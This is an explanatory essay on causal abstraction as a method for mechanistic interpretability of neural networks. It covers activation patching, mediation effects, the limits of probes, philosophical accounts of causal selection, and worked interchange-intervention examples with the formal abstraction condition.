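# Causal abstraction as a way to explain neural networks

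## Causal mechanisms and interventions in a neural network

Causal abstraction explains a neural network with a smaller causal model. The network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, governed by numbers (its weights) that are learned from data. The smaller model has only a few variables, each with a meaning that a person can follow, such as "the subject of the sentence is plural". It is correct if changing one of its variables has the same result as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. Other researchers have applied causal abstraction to weather patterns and human brains.

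### How a transformer computes

Most of this work concerns language models, and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

The network begins by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of this field's experiments, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a series of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small), each with two parts. The first part is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. The second part is a multi-layer perceptron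 (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the vectors. Each one adds its result to them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors entering the layer and h_next for the vectors leaving it. (The two lines omit a rescaling step, which Barez and colleagues treat as roughly linear for a fixed input.) The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the initial vectors plus everything the heads and MLPs have added, so a researcher can isolate one head's contribution as one term in the sum. But the terms are not independent, because a head in layer 9 takes as input a stream that already contains the output of a head in layer 4, and removing the earlier term changes the later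 one.

### The network as a causal model

A causal model consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from the values of others. Each function is a causal mechanism, whose inputs are the causes and whose output is the effect. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) defines the term the same way. Some papers, including *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), use "mechanism" for a whole chain of causes from input to output. The single function is the more convenient unit because a chain is several such functions in a row.

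A transformer meets the definition. Its variables are its activations, which are the numbers or vectors that its parts produce on a given input, and its weights and arithmetic determine the function for each of them. Mueller describes neural networks as complete causal graphs because they fully account for how any valid input becomes an output. An economist who builds a causal model of inflation has to guess at the variables and functions, and the model inevitably leaves things out. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate the smallest variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies.

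Neuroscientists work on a similar problem in brains, but with much poorer access. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists the differences. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs, without noise. They can also read the strength and sign of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would lack. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on or off with light, but doing so in an artificial network is trivial, and researchers elsewhere can repeat the operation on exactly the same neurons.

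A further advantage is that a researcher can run a network on the same sentence under any number of conditions and observe each outcome directly. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) draws this point from the statistics of clinical trials, where researchers cannot observe how the same patient would respond to drug A and to drug B at the same moment, and must compare averages over groups instead.

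Access to a network's internals does not by itself explain the network. Geiger and colleagues write that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, yet they remain opaque to us. Millière and Buckner (2024) similarly argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could write a whole language model as a single enormous composite function without anyone understanding its behaviour better. People still need a shorter account, and interventions give them some assurance that such an account is true of the network.

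### Interventions: ablation and patching

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. Geiger and colleagues define this formally as replacing the variable's function with a constant and leaving all other functions unchanged. If the variable is the output of an attention head in layer 4, nothing in layers 1 to 3 changes, while every later part that depends on the head computes a new result.

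The simplest kind of intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. The experimenter sets the part's activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to a value from an unrelated input. Mueller notes that researchers generally do not consider zero a principled choice, except for units whose default value is zero. Other parts may never be zero in normal operation, so the resulting damage may come more from the unusual value than from the loss of the part. Millière and Buckner compare ablation with brain lesion studies and see a similar weakness in both. A single neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, so disabling it disturbs more than the function under study.

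Patching is more selective. It uses a base input and a source input. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and stores the activation of one part, then runs the network on the base input, replacing that part's activation with the stored one. If the two inputs differ in only one respect, the stored activation can differ from the one it replaces only because of that difference.

Mueller illustrates the procedure with subject–verb agreement. The base input is "The manager", which takes "is", and the source input is "The managers", which takes "are". The measure is the logit difference, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", which is negative when the network favours the singular and positive when it favours the plural. Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The figures in the table are invented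 for illustration.

| Run | Logit of "is" | Logit of "are" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | 14.0 | 10.0 | −4.0 |
| "The managers" | 10.0 | 14.0 | +4.0 |
| "The manager", with the head's activation from "The managers" | 12.5 | 11.5 | −1.0 |
| "The managers", with the head's activation from "The manager" | 11.5 | 13.0 | +1.5 |

The patch changes the difference from −4.0 to −1.0, which is three quarters of the way to zero, where the singular and plural verbs would be equally likely. The input word is still "manager", so this head does affect agreement. It cannot be the only part that does, since "is" remains more likely.

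### Total, direct and indirect effects

The same table can be used to define three quantities from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that Vig and colleagues applied to language models. The standard illustration is a drug with a side effect. The drug acts on the disease, but it also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug, and any internal part can be treated as the mediator.

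The total effect is the change in the outcome when the input changes and everything follows: from −4.0 to +4.0, or 8.0. The indirect effect is the change that travels through the mediator, which one finds by keeping the input and giving the mediator the value it would have had under the other input. That is exactly what the patch did, and the result is 3.0. For the direct effect one does the reverse, changing the input while holding the mediator at its old value, and the last row of the table gives a change from −4.0 to +1.5, or 5.5. (Signs vary between authors. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, subtract the patched value from the unpatched one, so that the indirect effect here would be −3.0.)

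The indirect and direct effects add up to 8.5, not to the total effect of 8.0. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that, under the definitions of Vig and colleagues, the two are guaranteed to sum to the total only in linear models. Neural networks are not linear, and a head's contribution depends on what the other parts are doing. The effects do sum to 8.0 if one measures the indirect effect as the drop from the plain plural run to the plural run with the head held back (4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5, and 2.5 + 5.5 = 8.0). Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the effects in GPT-2 nearly added up anyway. Still, an indirect effect of 3.0 out of 8.0 does not mean that the head contributes a fixed share of the total effect.

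Their own experiments used a ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm, the logit difference. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, which gives about 92.6. Over 2,873 sentences about professions, the total effect averaged 112 for GPT-2 Small and 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so the effect comes from training. In a second set of sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, intervening on only 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

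In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) actually ran the agreement experiment. They swapped the number of the subject in sentences of six grammatical types. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with nearly zero when the weights were random. They then patched neurons one at a time and found that the pattern of indirect effects depended on the sentence. GPT-2 had one mechanism for agreement that was active only when the subject and verb were adjacent, and another for the remaining cases. Testing only the outputs would not have distinguished the two, since either can produce the correct verb. The same intervention on attention heads showed no consistent pattern, which suggests that a clear result depends on choosing the right kind of component.

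Patching each part separately identifies the parts that matter, while a circuit also includes the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim carries out a task. Its nodes are heads, MLPs or smaller units, and its edges are the flow of information between them. The best-known example involves induction heads. Given the sequence "ABABA", some heads attend to an earlier "A" and others to the token that followed it, and together they raise the probability of "B". Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which succeed if they recover the network's performance on a whole set of examples, from circuits that trace how the network reached its output on a single input.

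### Why a probe does not show use

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly looked inside networks with probes. A probe is a separate classifier that learns to predict some property from the network's activations, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network does not necessarily use it.

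Millière and Buckner give the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, though nothing in the pond uses it. Similarly, in the agreement case, the vector for "managers" has to differ from the vector for "manager" in some way, so a probe may well recover the noun's number from many places in the network, including places that don't influence the choice between "is" and "are".

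*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports tests on artificial data in which networks encoded linguistic properties incidentally. Smaller networks did as well on the main task as larger ones, but probes of them were less accurate, as one would expect if the larger networks stored information the task did not require. A probe can also learn the task itself from its own training data, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

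One response is to use a simple probe, which makes it less likely that the classifier computed the feature itself. But the information the probe finds may still have no effect on the network's output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, whereas a more complex one may infer features it does not use. That view overstates what linear probes show, because testing whether the network uses the information requires changing it and observing the output. Millière and Buckner cite an early case in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to locate activations associated with number agreement and then modified those activations, which improved the network's performance on agreement.

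### What "mechanistic" means

"Mechanistic interpretability" does not always refer to this kind of causal research. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four senses of the term in current use. They trace it to Chris Olah, who used it from 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" has two technical senses and two cultural ones. In the narrow technical sense, it means research that discovers causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output, at the level of its internal activations. This includes the patching experiments of Vig, Finlayson and their colleagues, but excludes studies that only compare inputs with outputs and probing studies without interventions. The broad technical sense covers any description of a network's internals, including those probing studies. The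 narrow cultural sense covers any research from the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

Usage has not settled since. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe the field by its search for mechanisms and deliberately include work from outside the community. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, count as mechanistic any study that examines how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour, which is close to the broad technical sense. Mueller would prefer the field to adopt the causal meaning, partly because it might encourage stricter tests.

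Causal abstraction is "mechanistic" in the narrow technical sense, since it judges an explanation by interventions. Some of its proponents would reserve the word for explanations that cover the complete causal pathway from input to output. Few have adopted that standard, and Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that even the induction head explanation does not meet it. A full explanation of how a network continues "ABABA" would also have to cover how it identifies the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier tokens leads it to predict "B".

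## Choosing what to leave out: distant causes or fine detail

A complete causal account of even a trivial event is too long to use, so any explanation has to leave out nearly all of it. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in a kitchen. A cook turned the toaster's dial to 9, its highest setting, and the wires stayed hot for several minutes. The bread dried out and charred. Smoke drifted into the alarm and scattered light onto a sensor. The sensor's current passed a threshold, and the siren sounded. Each step contains finer ones, down to the chemistry of charring, and the chain also runs further back, to the cook's wish for toast and the landlord's decision to install an alarm.

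An explanation can keep only the proximal causes, the ones nearest the outcome. For example, the alarm went off because smoke reached its sensor. Or it can keep the whole causal chain but describe it in less detail, as in "the dial was too high, so the toast burned, and the burning toast set off the alarm." This second explanation is a causal model with three variables: whether the dial was too high, whether the toast burned and whether the alarm went off. It leaves out the wires, the particles and the sensor.

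The two explanations are useful for different interventions. Someone who knows only that smoke reached the sensor can work out that opening a window might help, but not that a lower setting would have prevented the alarm. The three-variable model includes the dial, and it also implies that ejecting the bread early would have kept the alarm quiet even with the dial at 9. But it has no variable for smoke in the air, so it can't be used to predict the effect of opening a window. An explanation can also leave out both distant causes and fine detail. "Smoke reached its sensor" gives only a proximal cause, and describes it coarsely by omitting the scattered light.

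### The argument for abstraction

Saphra and Wiegreffe use this contrast to explain why interpretability researchers rely on causal abstraction. Their argument has five steps:

1. A good explanation gives causal mechanisms. Psychologists have found that people prefer such explanations to the other kinds that Aristotle distinguished, such as explaining a thing by its purpose.
2. Real causal models are complex and contain many possible pathways to an outcome, a point for which they cite the philosopher Germund Hesslow (1988). A complete explanation would be burdensome and counterproductive.
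3. Explanation therefore requires distillation, for which they cite Jacovi and Goldberg (2021).
4. People distill by keeping only proximal mechanisms. Here they cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2006).
5. Researchers can intervene anywhere in a neural network, so they do not have to stop at proximal mechanisms. They can distill by causal abstraction instead.

The third step is hard to dispute, as the toaster shows. The second and fourth depend on works that make somewhat different claims.

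Hesslow's chapter, "The problem of causal selection", appeared in Hilton's collection *Contemporary science and natural explanation* (1988). Readers on Hypothesis, an online annotation tool, have highlighted passages that appear to come from it. According to these passages, a normal event has many, perhaps infinitely many, causes, and people cite only some of them, usually the events immediately before the effect. This supports Saphra and Wiegreffe's fourth step. But people also use other criteria, such as whether a cause was abnormal or unexpected, and the chapter suggests that most observers would find some truth in each. It also gives a good counterexample to always choosing the nearest cause. Nobody explains an action by mentioning the release of acetylcholine from the motor nerve endings, although that release comes much closer to the movement than the person's reasons do.

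Having many causes is also different from having many pathways. The hot wires, the charred bread and the smoke all cause the alarm, but they lie on a single pathway. If a pan on the stove had also been smoking enough to set off the alarm without the toast, there would have been a second pathway. The chapter discusses a case of this kind, the economic historian Robert Fogel's argument about railroads. The more likely it is that canals would have carried the goods without the railroads, the less important the railroads seem. One reader objects in the margin that a possible substitute is a poor reason to dismiss what actually happened. The same disagreement arises over neural networks whenever one part produces a result that another part could have produced.

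According to Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*, people explain an event by fitting it under a general pattern, and the pattern determines which causes are relevant. Lightning explains a forest fire because lightning can start fires under certain conditions. The presence of oxygen does not explain the fire, nor does the fact that the lightning struck at 22:04 or on a Tuesday. Lombrozo does not claim that people keep only proximal mechanisms, and proximity cannot be the reason they leave out oxygen, since oxygen is directly involved in the burning.

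Her review supports the first step better. People asked to find the cause of an event overwhelmingly requested information about possible mechanisms, rather than about which factors tend to accompany the event. She also describes an experiment in which Bob Rehder taught participants about artificial categories, such as a made-up species of ant, and asked whether a property of one item would also hold for another. Without an explanation, participants relied on overall similarity. Once they heard that a particular feature caused the property, they extended the property to whatever shared that feature, and similarity had almost no effect. People are therefore likely to ignore the causes an explanation leaves out when they make predictions about new cases.

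### How people choose from a causal chain

Experiments show a preference for near causes. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) had people rate the key events in sequences that led to bad outcomes, and people tended to rate later events as more causal than earlier ones. In *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) found the same tendency in chains of physical events. But when the distant cause was a human action, participants traced causality back through the nearer cause to that action. In the kitchen example, this suggests that people would blame a short circuit less than the smoke it caused, but would trace the cause back through the smoke to a cook who turned the dial.

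A second experiment by Hilton and colleagues examined why. People might choose a cause because the outcome happens more often with it than without it (covariation), or because it is enough to bring the outcome about (sufficiency). Participants' choices correlated more strongly with their judgements of sufficiency. Those judgements also accounted for some, but not all, of the difference between human and physical causes.

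*Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments on causal chains with bad outcomes, such as forest fires. If a man starts a fire with a bad motive and it does harm, people rate his action as more of a cause than a later physical event, such as a strong wind. When two people do the same thing one after the other, participants tend to name the later person as the cause, but this tendency almost disappears if only the earlier person broke a rule, even one unrelated to the outcome.

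These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people keep only proximal mechanisms. A better general account might be that people compare what happened with what could easily have happened instead. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) proposes that people tend to imagine alternatives that are both likely in advance and similar to the actual events. In the case of a forest fire, nearly all such alternatives include oxygen but many lack the lightning, which would explain why people single out the lightning as the cause. The proposal does not refer directly to a cause's position in the chain.

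People who leave oxygen out when explaining a fire still know that the fire needed it, as Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2024) point out in *Plural causes*. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) separates inferring what happened from selecting which causes to highlight. It reports an experiment in which 215 participants explained outcomes in scenarios where they could not observe some of the variables and might have to infer them from the outcome.

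That distinction weakens Saphra and Wiegreffe's fifth step. Being able to intervene anywhere in a network makes inference much easier, because researchers can establish what each part contributed. But they still have to decide which of those contributions to include in an explanation. They can stop near the output, and some circuits do omit the upstream causes of the parts they contain.

The contrast with human explanation also depends on whose explanations are being compared. In most of the experiments, people judge single causes of single events. Konuk and colleagues describe theirs as the first systematic study of cases where people select several causes together. In *Causal Selection and the Pathway Concept*, Ross observes that scientists often pick out several factors along a causal pathway, and argues that they have principled reasons for doing so. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains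 Causal Selection*, treats judgements that single out a cause as just one kind of causal judgement among many. A biologist who explains a disease by a pathway with four named steps is doing something close to causal abstraction. Saphra and Wiegreffe are right that abstraction can retain distant causes, but ordinary scientific explanation can retain them too.

### How much detail makes a difference

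Someone who keeps the whole route still has to choose how coarsely to describe it. Philosophers have a standard for this called proportionality, which says that a description of a cause should include all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and nothing more. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in the 1990s with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. It sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Explaining the peck by saying the triangle was scarlet is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and saying it was coloured is too general, because the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one.

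James Woodward later restated proportionality in terms of interventions. In the toaster example, suppose the dial goes from 1 to 9 and bread burns, setting off the alarm, at any setting above 6. "The dial was at 9" is too specific an explanation of the alarm, since turning the dial down to 8 would have changed nothing. "The toaster was on" is too general, since it also covers settings 1 to 6, which don't set off the alarm. "The dial was above 6" covers exactly the settings that do. A model that merges 7, 8 and 9 into the single value "too high" therefore loses nothing that affects the alarm. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) summarises a similar argument for moderately abstract explanations by the philosopher Thomas Blanchard. If an explanation is too abstract, the listener cannot tell which interventions would have changed the outcome, but it should leave out details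 that don't help to distinguish between interventions.

The right amount of detail depends on the effect being explained. If the question is how soon the alarm went off, the difference between 7 and 9 may matter a great deal. When a language model has to choose between "is" and "are", "the subject is plural" may be exactly the right description of the cause, because replacing "managers" with "doctors" would still lead to "are". But the exact logits will probably differ between the two nouns, so an explanation of the logits needs to include more than the subject's grammatical number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that the right precision, and how to measure it, depend on the purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical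 system needs a finer account than someone who wants to steer or monitor a model.

Proportionality applies to one causal link at a time, so we can't use it to choose between explaining the alarm by the dial and explaining it by the smoke. It may also favour complicated descriptions. If thick slices burn above 7, thin ones above 5 and frozen ones never, then the proportional cause is a list of alternatives joined by "or". *Specificity and Redundant Causation* defends the view that true causal claims can cite something unspecific, and perhaps even something disjunctive. The list would then be a legitimate cause, though still a complicated one. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, proposes a different principle, a trade-off between how abstract an explanation is and how stable it is. She argues against the view, common since John Stuart Mill, that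 only practical interests decide which factors count as causes and which as background conditions.

People's preferences are an unreliable way to set the level of detail. Blom and colleagues tested this with Consensus, a reasoning system that draws conclusions such as "this vessel was fishing illegally" and records every logical step. They turned each record into a graph of causes and applied up to three rules, each removing one type of information. This produced progressively simpler explanations, all of which still had to support the same conclusion. Then 123 online participants and five industry experts rated examples from maritime patrol and weather prediction.

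Participants generally preferred the more complex explanations, but not the full record. Blom and colleagues had to apply at least the rule that removes low-level logical steps. Satisfaction depended mainly on whether the causes fitted together. Participants gave lower ratings to complex explanations that included common sense or unnecessary background knowledge, though what counted as unnecessary varied with the scenario and the person. The five experts, for example, did not need the background, but five people are too few to conclude much about experts in general. Still, it is plausible that people want many of the causes but few of the inference steps.

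The earlier studies that Blom and colleagues review differ on whether people prefer simpler or more detailed explanations. In Lombrozo's experiments on invented alien diseases, participants generally favoured explanations with fewer causes, unless they had information about probabilities that favoured a more complex one. Zemla and colleagues collected explanations from sites such as Reddit and found that people gave higher ratings to those with more causal mechanisms. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that participants preferred detailed explanations even when the details were causally irrelevant. That last result suggests that judging an explanation of a neural network by how satisfying it is can be misleading. For example, a language model's own account of how it added two numbers might satisfy a reader without describing the computation it performed.

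Blom and colleagues required simplified explanations to lead the reader to the same conclusion as the full record. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard, because a high-level model must also give the right results when someone changes its variables. A model could meet this standard perfectly and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Whether the result is small enough to understand

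Every network is a perfectly faithful high-level model of itself, but this model is no help because it is no smaller than the network. At the other extreme is a model with only two variables, the input and the output, but the function connecting them may be as complicated as the whole network. A useful explanation has to lie somewhere in between, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't guarantee that one exists.

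Ayonrinde and Jaburi approach this problem through compression. A pendulum's position over time follows a pattern, so an equation and the starting conditions can replace a long table of measurements. Random noise has no shorter description because it has no pattern. They argue that neural networks generalise to new inputs to the extent that they have learned the structure in their training data, which gives interpretability researchers structure to find. They acknowledge that networks may also memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. If a network has memorised a thousand unrelated telephone numbers, a faithful explanation of how it recalls them might not be much shorter than the list.

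A short description isn't necessarily an understandable one, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original but no easier to understand. Similarly, a high-level model could have only three variables, each standing for something no person can grasp. People could learn some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that remain out of reach alien concepts. If the network's behaviour depends heavily on them, interpretability may be very limited.

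Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that this will not happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. They regard some version as a precondition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, but do not argue that it is true. They also leave it to others to define the complexity class and specify how to measure "most". They cite several cases in which researchers found genuine algorithms inside networks. Those cases show that some behaviour has an understandable explanation, but not how much behaviour does.

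Even the strong principle would not guarantee a usable explanation. It allows people sufficient time, memory aids and other tools, so it could be true of an explanation that takes a team ten years to work through. Under the weak principle, the part of a network's behaviour that people cannot understand might be small but still include the rare case that matters most, such as a dangerous action on one input in a million. A model that explains most behaviour could therefore be good enough for a linguist studying agreement but inadequate for a safety assessment of the same network.

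A researcher who cannot find a small and faithful model can accept a less exact match in return for fewer variables, or explain the network on a narrower range of inputs. For example, an explanation of subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 can be simpler if it covers only adjacent subjects and verbs and leaves out the network's other agreement mechanism. It will be wrong about some sentences outside that range, so the range has to be part of the explanation.

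## Stating the explanation as a smaller causal model and testing it

To test an explanation, a researcher has to state it precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong. In causal abstraction, this means writing down a small causal model and naming the parts of the network that carry each variable. The researcher can then use the model to predict what the network will output after a change to one of those parts, make the change, and compare the actual output with the prediction.

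### Swapping a value in a network that adds

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a network that takes three numbers, x, y and z, and always returns their correct sum. Between the input and the output it has three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. The test has four steps:

1. Write the high-level model. Here the hypothesis is that the network first computes S1 = x + y, keeps z separately as w, and then outputs S1 + w.
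2. Name the part of the network that carries each variable. Suppose L3 carries S1, L1 carries w, and L2 does nothing.
3. Choose a base input and a source input, and work out the prediction. On the base [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On the source [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. Running the high-level model on the base with S1 set to 9 gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by patching L3's activation from the source into the run on the base.

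Steps 3 and 4 together are an interchange intervention. If the network also returns 14, the researcher has some evidence that L3 carries x + y. A network that worked differently would usually return something else:

| What L3 carries | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 1 + 3 + 5 | 9 |
| x | 4 + 3 + 5 | 12 |
| x + y | 9 + 5 | 14 |
| y + z | 1 + 11 | 12 |
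| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

All five networks give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so comparing those answers can't tell them apart. A result of 12 would refute the hypothesis without showing whether L3 carries x or y + z. The source [2, 7, 6] would distinguish those two, because the result would be 10 if L3 carries x and 14 if it carries y + z. But the original hypothesis also predicts 14, so this source would be a poor test of it. A single pair can match by chance, so researchers need to test many pairs.

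The researcher doesn't have to know how L3 encodes its number. If L3 represents 9 as −0.3, the swap copies −0.3. Geiger and colleagues define the translation implicitly, with L3's activation on an input standing for whatever value S1 has on that input. If L3 has the same activation on two inputs with different values of x + y, there is no consistent translation, and the researcher can tell that the proposed match is wrong before making any swaps.

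### The formal condition

The match between the two models gives each high-level variable a group of network variables and a function that translates the group's values into values of that variable. The groups cannot overlap, and some network variables, such as L2, may belong to none of them. Together, these translations form a function τ, which turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model. They also determine a function ω, which turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model.

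Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, and Solve for the values that all variables take once a model has run. Geiger and colleagues call H a constructive abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

The two sides must give the same result. On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and then translates the result. In the example, this means running the network on [1, 3, 5] with L3's activation taken from a run on [4, 5, 6], and reading off S1 = 9, w = 5 and an output of 14. On the right, the researcher first translates the intervention into "set S1 to 9" and then runs the high-level model, which also gives S1 = 9, w = 5 and an output of 14.

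The equation covers every high-level variable, but interchange interventions usually compare only the outputs, so the practical test is weaker than the definition.

### Where the condition came from

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) examines when two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. It gives total cholesterol as an example of a failure. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it increased heart disease and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects, so a causal model with the total as its only cause cannot be consistent with one that separates LDL from HDL.

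Rubenstein and colleagues call a consistent translation an exact transformation. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one possible intervention on the detailed system. The translation must also preserve order, so if one low-level intervention includes all the changes made by another, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this definition allows too much. Because it applies to models with probabilities, the right choice of probabilities can hide an important difference between two models. It also lets the researcher choose how interventions translate separately from how states translate, which can hide differences in what one can change at each level. They proposed a series of stricter definitions in which τ determines how interventions translate. The strictest is constructive abstraction,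 where each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables.

One of their examples has 99 voters and two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33, and the final count with the winning side. This works if the only interventions are to run or withdraw an advertisement. But making voter 3 vote in favour has no clear high-level counterpart, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 people. An explanation at the group level is therefore correct only for a stated set of interventions. Constructive abstraction, as *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates it, requires that set to be large enough to produce every possible intervention on the high-level model.

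Geiger and colleagues adapt this theory to neural networks. They drop the probabilities, since the networks they study are deterministic. They also allow translations that leave some values undefined. This suits interchange interventions, because an activation that no input produces has no high-level meaning. Their main addition concerns variables that share neurons.

### How many variables to posit

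A model with only an input and an output always satisfies the condition. For the adding network, this model is "output = x + y + z", which is true of all five networks in the table. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to a chosen one, has the same limit. Geiger and colleagues point out that it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, whatever happens inside them.

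A network also always passes the test when it is used as a model of itself. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that translating a model into itself is an exact transformation, which they regard as a sanity check on the definition.

Between these extremes, each added variable brings new predictions that could fail. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where the correct output is True only if both pairs match or neither does. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable for whether each pair matches, and it outputs whether the two variables are equal. For example, on the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the output is False. On the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), only the second pair matches. Replacing either variable's value in the base with its value from the source should change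 the output to True.

With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so a model of the behaviour alone makes 81 predictions. Swapping in values from one source input gives 81², or 6,561, combinations of inputs, and swapping both variables from two different sources gives 81³, or 531,441. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, assigned four neurons to each intermediate variable, and confirmed with code that every swap gave the predicted result. Because they designed the network to pass, this test shows that the method works as intended but doesn't show that trained networks solve the task in the same way.

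An intermediate variable can also be too crude to explain much. Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation experiment amounts to testing a model whose three variables are the input, the output, and whether the researcher has removed a particular part of the network. This test can show that the network uses the part, but not what the part represents or how later parts use it.

A smaller causal model can have fewer values as well as fewer variables. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others, and merging values. They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden neurons and returns the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. The first neuron holds a − b, the second b − a (each replaced by 0 if negative), and the third a + b. The output is half the total of all three. They drop the third neuron, merge the first two into one variable,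 and reduce its values to 1 if a is the larger number and 0 if b is. The high-level model returns a when the variable is 1 and b when it is 0.

They present this as a valid abstraction, but it fails an interchange intervention. With (3, 8) as the base and (5, 2) as the source, the merged variable is set to 1, so the high-level model predicts the base's first number, 3. In the network, the first two neurons now hold 3 and 0, the third still holds 3 + 8 = 11, and the output is half of 14, which is 7. The prediction is wrong because the network uses the size of the difference between the two numbers, while the merged variable records only which is larger. A model whose variable is the size of the difference, and whose output is half of (difference + a + b), correctly gives 7. This model describes what the network does, though it is harder to read than "return the larger number".

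### Variables that share neurons

In the examples so far, each high-level variable has its own neurons. In trained networks, one neuron often helps represent several things, so there may be no separate groups of neurons for the variables. Geiger and colleagues handle this by describing the activations in different coordinates.

They give the example of a network that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs, p and q, are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold p and q after a rotation of 20 degrees, so that each neuron contains some of both:

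first neuron = 0.94p + 0.34q

second neuron = −0.34p + 0.94q

The output is 1 if undoing the rotation gives two numbers that add up to 2. Suppose a researcher thinks the first neuron carries p. The base input has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source input has p = 1 and q = 0. Replacing the base's p with the source's should make both values 1 and the output 1. But patching the first neuron leaves both neurons at 0.94. Undoing the rotation then gives 0.56 and 1.20, which add up to about 1.77, so the output stays at 0.

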